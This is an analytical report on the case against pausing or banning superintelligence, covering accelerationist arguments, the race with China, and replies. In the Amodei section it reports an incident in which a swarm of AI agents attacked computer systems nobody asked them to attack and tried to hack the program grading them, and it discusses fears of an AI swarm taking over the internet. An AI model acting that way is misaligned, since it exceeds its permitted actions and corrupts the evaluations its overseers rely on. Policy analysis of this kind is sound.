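# The case against pausing or banning superintelligence: accelerationists, the race with China, and the replies

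## What is being proposed, and who opposes it

Several leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Since 2023, researchers, public figures and, more recently, the companies' own staff have asked governments to slow, pause or ban this work. Opponents reply that slowing AI would lead to more deaths and concentrate power, or that it would let China take the lead.

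People who want a halt mostly fear loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system far more capable than its makers will keep doing what they want, and a mistake might be impossible to fix. Supporters of a halt therefore want no one to build such a system until that problem is solved.

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little, and the differences would matter in a law. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify while still doing badly at some. The term became less clear in September 2026, when the Trump administration made "Super Intelligence" its official name for AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more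 data centers*. This report uses the older, narrower meaning.

### Pause or ban, alone or together

A pause is a temporary stop to training AI systems above some level of capability. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, usually until stated conditions are met. A six-month pause expires unless its supporters argue successfully for extending it, while a ban stays in place until someone shows that its conditions hold, which puts the burden of proof on developers.

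The two proposals also cover different training runs. A pause on everything above today's best model stops the next big run, while a ban on superintelligence lets companies train anything short of it. But under a ban, somebody has to judge before training starts which runs might produce superintelligence.

It matters even more who has to stop. A unilateral halt is a pause or ban that one country adopts whatever its rivals do, while a mutual halt binds the United States, China and other capable states together. The race argument is the claim that the United States must not halt because China would continue and gain the advantage. This is an objection to a unilateral halt. It doesn't work unchanged against a mutual halt, since China would have stopped too. Opponents have to argue instead that China would never sign, or that it would sign and cheat. That moves the dispute to verification, the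 technical and legal means of checking that another state is keeping an agreement. In much of the public debate, one side attacks a unilateral halt while the other defends a mutual one.

### The 2023 letter

The call for a pause first reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. The labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond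 a reasonable doubt".

That is a lot to do in six months, and the signatories did not say what should happen if nobody managed it. The request was otherwise fairly narrow. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not mean to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. It cited human cloning and human germline modification as precedents, because societies had held back from both when they could probably have gone ahead. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the labs carried on training.

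### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

Two and a half years later, the same organisation called for a ban instead of a pause. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public has also given its "strong" buy-in.

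The proposal has no end date, and it doesn't specify who would certify the consensus, how to measure the buy-in, or which countries would have to join. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, disputes the label "ban". Hardin quotes him calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It still counts as a ban in this report because development would be illegal until the conditions were met.

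The range of signatories drew most of the attention. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers alive, signed alongside Steve Bannon, who served President Trump, and Susan Rice, who served President Obama. So did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures within the first days, and the total was 134,015 by August 2026. Worry about superintelligence crosses party lines, as the list shows, but the signatories may not agree on what a government should do once a ban begins.

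The organisers released a poll alongside the Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Advocates most often cite its figure of 64%, which, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), combines people who want work on superhuman AI suspended until someone proves it safe with people who want it banned outright. The figure therefore overstates support for a permanent ban, but it matches the Statement fairly well, since the Statement's ban is also conditional.

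In the same poll, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This seems to overstate the result, because the 95% appears to count everyone outside the 5%, including people who would be content with fast development under rules. The poll also comes from the organisation that ran the campaign, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat it. Despite the support for a halt, a majority of respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive, according to the fuller analysis from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

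### The 2026 employee letter

In July 2026 the request came from people inside the industry, in a short statement to the US government titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported its publication in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By September the statement had 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

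The signatories worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The companies think they may be close to it, and the signatories see a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such work. As The Decoder pointed out, they did not ask anyone to use those tools.

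To explain why nobody is slowing down now, the signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival therefore depends on coordination. Defenders of racing start from much the same observation but conclude that the United States needs to win.

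### Amodei's slowdown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed that letter and then went beyond it. He wants a regulated slowdown but opposes a general pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of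 hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
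3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

"Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote. He thought the 2023 letter had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought people could learn a great deal from the models, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

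*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the follow-up in November, was firmer both in rejecting a pause and in proposing regulation. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. If he and his colleagues came to believe otherwise, he wrote, they would stop. He then outlined a law for frontier companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts: risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use it internally, compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to improve the next one, and capability thresholds. The testers could block a training run as well as a release, which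 would feel very much like a pause to the company concerned. Amodei is therefore closer to the people who want a pause than his language suggests, although he would stop only particular models for particular failings, while they would stop every company.

The waiting period has drawn the most criticism. Amodei suggested that the law start with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, interpreted the gap between the two periods as a sign of pressure from investors and the race.

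In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants a full stop, estimates how much time the proposed waits would buy. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, the voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had asked for in September. Both figures assume no progress during a wait, which Häggström calls optimistic. Staff could keep working with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

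Häggström thinks that a company on course for catastrophe should stop regardless of what its competitors do. This kind of unilateral halt, by a firm rather than a country, is the subject of a separate, ongoing debate under the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness").

Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should get to police itself, especially at the suggestion of Amodei, whose company was winning. Rivals including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Elon Musk, backed Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the draft law was less well received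 outside Anthropic.

### Two kinds of opponent

The people who reject a halt fall into two families, and they disagree with each other about something basic: whether the danger is real.

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with few or no legal limits. The best known is probably the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Some belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and treats faster technological growth as a moral good. Most accelerationists deny that superintelligence threatens human extinction. They think a halt would give up cures and prosperity to avoid an imaginary disaster, and would give whoever enforces it power over the technology.

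The other group consists of national-security writers, some of whom accept the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence soon and thinks it could go catastrophically wrong. He still wants the United States to race, because he thinks a lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that a country comfortably ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety.

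Different things could change these opponents' minds. Strong evidence that companies can't control their most advanced systems would undercut the typical accelerationist, who says there is little to fear. It would move Aschenbrenner much less, since he already accounts for that risk. A mutual halt that each side could verify would answer much of Aschenbrenner's worry, if anyone could bring it about, but the accelerationist would object just as much as before because it would still delay cures.

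Many people hold parts of both the accelerationist position and the one based on the race with China. Amodei, for example, stresses the benefits of AI, as accelerationists do, and fears authoritarian states, as those worried about China do. But he does not share the accelerationists' confidence that the danger is imaginary or their dislike of regulation.

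## The accelerationist case against any slowdown

Accelerationists give several separate reasons for building AI as fast as possible, some much better than others. The founders of e/acc derived a duty to accelerate from physics. Andreessen relied on economics and on the number of people who die waiting for better medicine. In 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks pressed the argument that rules on AI would protect the power of the companies that helped to write them.

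### A duty from physics

e/acc began in audio chats on Twitter. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, described its origins in a conversation with Andreessen, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The founders first bonded, he recalled, by mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk. They disliked "those that seek to control our lives" in general.

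Verdon and his co-authors set out the theory in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. They take this to mean that a future is exponentially more likely the more usable energy its matter captures and turns into entropy. They argue that life copies itself because more copies use up energy faster, and that intelligence helps living things find more of it. They describe companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful organisms. They conclude that people should speed this process up and follow the "will of the universe".

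They also use biology to argue against regulation. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection holds, roughly, that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. They argue that regulation suppresses variety and so slows adaptation, and that regulators work from models far too simple for something as chaotic as an economy.

The physical argument for the claim about likely futures is weaker than it looks. The theorem behind it compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. By itself, the theorem doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use.

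Even if it did, the duty wouldn't follow, because a future can be likely without being desirable. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. According to a contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, e/acc's defenders tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. If that is true, a ban can't do any harm and nobody needs to accelerate anything, and if it is false, people need some other reason to go along with the universe.

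The founders also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and expect minds to move into machines. If energy use were the only measure, a future in which AI replaced humanity might count as a success. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a sympathetic account, calls it a smear to say that e/acc would accept this, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse. It says the main disagreement is over whether markets alone make AI behave well.

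That seems to me to describe the crux correctly only if "markets" means ordinary competition, and in that case Fisher's theorem gives little reason for reassurance. Selection improves a population by eliminating its failures. This works well when a failure destroys one company, but if a failure destroyed humanity, nothing would be left to select from.

### Machines without wants

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that human intelligence produced nearly everything people value, from medicine to music, and that AI will add enormously to that intelligence. He thinks the fear that AI might kill everyone is a category error, because evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what observation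 would prove people who hold this fear wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

Most people who worry about loss of control don't think that AI has to come alive first. A chess program has no desires, but it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. They worry about a much more capable system that pursues an objective effectively and treats human interference as an obstacle. The rogue swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 shows that software can act against its owners' wishes without being alive. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but it is the kind of observation Andreessen was asking for, so his complaint that the worry is untestable is less convincing now.

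Andreessen is also inconsistent about what AI is. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen describes AI as an infinitely compassionate tutor when listing its benefits, but as mere code when dismissing its risks.

The essay's argument about enforcement is better. Andreessen points out that AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to get, since anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers. He argues that stopping people from building it would take a world government that monitored every computer, and "we would not have a society left to protect". He would rather use AI for defense and prosecute people who commit crimes with it.

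This argument works well against a ban on all AI, which hardly anyone proposes. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centers, which a government can find without inspecting laptops. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a ban that lasted for decades might have to cover smaller and smaller clusters. Andreessen's worry would then become more realistic the longer the ban lasted.

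### Growth, Hayek and nuclear power

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) made the broader economic case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only one left because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. In his view, everything else people want, including welfare programs and national defense, depends on that growth. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

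If that figure is right, slowing a useful technology mostly hurts the public rather than the billionaires who build it. But a company that captures only a small part of its product's benefits may also bear only a small part of the damage, and then it will take more risk than the public would choose.

Andreessen also relies on Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem. Economic information, such as what customers want and what things cost to make, is scattered among millions of people. No central planner can collect it all, so economies rely on prices to convey it. This is a good reason to doubt that officials could pick the best uses of AI, but a weaker reason to leave extinction risk to the market. Prices don't reflect that risk, because nobody can sell insurance against extinction and customers can't respond to it by switching suppliers.

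Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. The precautionary principle tells governments to hold back a technology until someone has shown that it is safe, and he calls its use against nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. President Nixon wanted 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country built only a fraction of them. It burned coal and gas instead, and the air pollution killed people. Regulators who looked only at the dangers of reactors overlooked those deaths.

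The nuclear power example is a serious objection to a halt. But after reactor accidents, even Chernobyl, people were still alive to improve the next design. Supporters of a halt think the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no one to correct it, so they want more caution than nuclear power needed. If they are wrong about that, the nuclear comparison is a strong argument against a halt.

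### How many lives a delay costs

Andreessen writes in the manifesto, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that an AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word, because by that standard anyone who votes for a smaller medical research budget is also a murderer. The claim about lives is more serious, and a simple calculation shows to what extent it holds.

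About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world population of about 8.3 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then let 0.75% of the people now alive die, while extinction would kill all of them. If only present lives count, the delay is worth it when it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9%.

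The cost grows with the length of the delay and shrinks if AI would prevent fewer deaths. These are the cuts in extinction risk that a delay needs to achieve, in percentage points:

| Length of delay | AI would prevent every death | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 10 years | 7.5 | 0.75 |

All four figures are slightly too high, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. For example, if a 20% risk remains after a one-year delay, the required cut is 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.75.

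A short pause is therefore easy to justify if the risk is substantial and a year of work would reduce it a little. A ten-year pause is much harder to justify. If the risk of extinction is 5%, then under the assumptions least favorable to delay, a ten-year pause isn't justified even if it removes the risk completely. If the risk is 30%, the pause would have to remove up to a quarter of it.

The top case is extreme, though, because new treatments need trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A ban on superintelligence would also leave researchers free to use weaker AI in medicine, so the only lives lost to the delay would be those that superintelligence could save and weaker systems couldn't. Even Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, doesn't expect it to happen immediately. He does feel the harm of waiting, because his father died of a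 disease that became curable a few years later.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether a delay would reduce the risk. If companies spent the year building up computing power and did no safety work, people would die during the delay without making anyone else safer.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most careful treatment of this trade-off. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Since 170,000 people die every day, he argues, never building superintelligence would be fatal for everyone now alive.

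His simplest model compares building it immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

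(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. Bostrom also concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, and in later versions of the model he gives extra years less weight the longer a life already is.

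In the more useful models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. When the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch as soon as possible. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch.

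One simplification in these models favors haste. Bostrom assumes that people face a constant risk of death before superintelligence and have 40 years left to live on average, which implies a one in 40, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. The actual death rate is 0.75% a year, so over a short delay his models count more than three times as many deaths as would occur. Realistic death rates would make somewhat longer waits optimal, although the gap between modeled and actual deaths narrows over several decades as today's young people age.

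In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so an earlier pause would come when safety work is less productive. The later pause only helps if the developers can study such a system without losing control of it, and if they are willing to wait when the tests go badly.

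If treatments that didn't require superintelligence were about to slow aging by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Ban advocates therefore have a reason to support medical AI as strongly as accelerationists do.

The largest limitation of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stated in its subtitle, is that it counts only existing people and gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In a note on the forum version of the paper, he warns that finding the best date all things considered would require including other factors.

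A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a view which counts only existing people shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people born thousands of years from now. But the fact that governments behave this way doesn't justify it. As came up in another exchange about the paper, existing people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as good lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

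In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits only partly. Bostrom would accept a great deal of risk to save people now alive, but unlike Andreessen, he takes the danger seriously and wants a pause at the end of development.

### Who benefits from the rules

Accelerationists also argue that regulation would concentrate power. Andreessen uses an old story from economics about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because ending legal sales made them rich. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who honestly fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free, open-source models. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, as when Congress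 passed a law after the 2008 financial crisis that was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks grew larger.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of what economists call regulatory capture. It compares him to brand-name drug makers who design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

Sacks made a similar case when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI czar until March. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported his answer that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence, they can agree not to build it. But he opposed an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an approval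 process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause.

Sacks also doubted the companies' sincerity. He told CBS News in an interview that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had helped set off the new push for regulation, and Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. When Amodei outlined his law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

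Sacks's challenge is a fair test of sincerity, but it overlooks the competitive pressure the employees described in July. Companies that agree to hold back their products to escape that pressure may violate antitrust law, so the agreement he recommends might need some of the legal protection he rejects. Some people who don't want faster AI also object to the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks.

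Product liability is also a limited deterrent. It can make a company careful about injuries it could afford to pay for, but it does much less to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and it does nothing to deter one that would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in an August reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and the tests Anthropic favors are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the most capable systems need so much computing power. In his view, releasing models openly only shifts some of that power to whoever owns the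 most chips.

Those exemptions are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but they don't protect a challenger that grows large enough to reach the frontier. A power to block releases could also be especially hard on open-source developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic also had a lot to gain in 2026. Karpf notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Both Karpf and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, want regulation that the industry doesn't write. Fear of capture can lead people to support independent regulation as easily as no regulation.

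The cartel charge is weakest against a ban on superintelligence. An approval process can shut out competitors while the leading companies keep selling better models. Under a ban, those companies would keep their existing customers, but they would lose the product they are spending the most to build, and their rivals could catch up with what they already have.

Andreessen and his firm have shown little sign of changing their minds. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode about the manifesto. The manifesto lists Beff Jezos and his fellow e/acc founder bayeslord among its "patron saints". The Trump administration has been less consistent. By August it was reportedly planning to test frontier models before their release. Amodei welcomed the plan, but the manifesto's patron saints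 would presumably count it as a deceleration. Sacks isn't a pure accelerationist either, since he told the companies they were free to slow down, and someone who believes that every delay kills people would object to a voluntary slowdown as much as to a compulsory one.

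## The argument that a halt would hand the lead to China

Someone can accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still oppose a halt, because they expect China to build it anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of this race argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Most other versions use only some of his premises.

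### Aschenbrenner's five premises

His reasoning comes down to this:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever leads in it a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to overpower every rival.
2. China can compete, and it wouldn't stop if the United States did.
3. A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
4. A country with a comfortable lead can spend part of it on safety.
5. The United States can get a good agreement only once it is clearly winning.

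Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a lead in superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of one to three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks it would even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

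This is the most speculative of the five premises, and a lot depends on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, falling behind would harm a country, but it could recover, as Aschenbrenner says it can from falling behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles.

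Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete through chips, electricity and theft. In 2024 Chinese firms could already make AI chips that he estimated were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. Over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key ideas or copy a finished model. He expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what superintelligence meant for national power.

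He fears a Chinese victory because a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but robots would not refuse. He says his argument doesn't rely on American values being better. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world where people can still find and correct their mistakes. He also admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and judges it by its record. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower a dictator too. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it also matters much less which country builds it.

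Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of AI is a reason to race, because a lead gives developers time to make their systems safe. He thinks they may need to stop for, say, six months in the middle of runaway self-improvement to do this. A country two years ahead could stop that long and keep its lead, but one only two months ahead couldn't, and would probably rush. Ban advocates reply that racing creates much of the danger that the lead is supposed to protect against.

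He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", at least while the race is close. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each would keep thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by secretly building more would gain little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheats gains everything, and each will fear that the other is about to try. He would therefore offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly going to win. China would get a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return would accept limits on dangerous AI.

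The first three premises are enough to oppose a unilateral halt. To oppose a mutual halt, Aschenbrenner also needs to claim that agreements made before anyone has won the race are unstable. His position allows an American pause if it is shorter than the American lead, so the length of that lead matters a great deal to his argument.

### Politicians and think tanks

Andreessen had made a simpler version of the argument a year earlier. Near the end of the 2023 essay that his firm a16z published, he wrote that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and plans to spread that system abroad. He called China achieving global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) quotes his closing line, "We win, they lose." Andreessen denies that AI could escape human control, so he does not value a lead as a way to gain time for safety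 work. But he did find the argument politically useful. He noticed that policymakers responded differently once someone mentioned China, according to Mollman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people would call superintelligence. They wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI companies and give the project the highest defense priority for supplies. All 12 members voted to approve the report. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *U.S.-China commission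 pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

The Trump administration usually describes a different race. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) begins by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI, on the grounds that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. That is mainly a claim about market share. A month earlier, Beall (2025) had told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one toward superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would take the United States out of only the second. The Action Plan's opening argument is therefore a weak objection to a narrow ban, but a stronger one to a pause on all frontier training.

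President Trump did not distinguish between the two races when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to.

Think tanks have combined the race argument with the accelerationist case. In December 2025, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that a ban would weaken national security and that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Castro's response, ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), again cited lost medical and economic benefits alongside the loss to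 American competitiveness. The race objection is serious for any such bill because Congress can't bind Chinese companies. A law that took effect only when China adopted a similar one would avoid this objection.

The American Enterprise Institute responded to the Statement on Superintelligence within five days with *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025), whose title suggests the accelerationist objection more than the one about China. James Pethokoukis, who works at the institute, addressed China the following May in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026). He asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI in late 2022. The scenario is a good way to make Americans feel what second place would be like, but it provides little evidence about whether China is trying to build superintelligence.

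### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying has come from technology companies, which benefit from the narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of it to a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission's members, many of them from the industry, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for much more federal spending on AI.

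People with an interest in a claim can still be right about it, so Chinese conduct is better evidence than American motives. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, is the clearest counterexample to the view that China isn't racing. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence and described human-level AI as only a step on the way. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing it four weeks later. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from that October about Chinese talk of superintelligence, as a contrast to their view that China doesn't appear to be racing.

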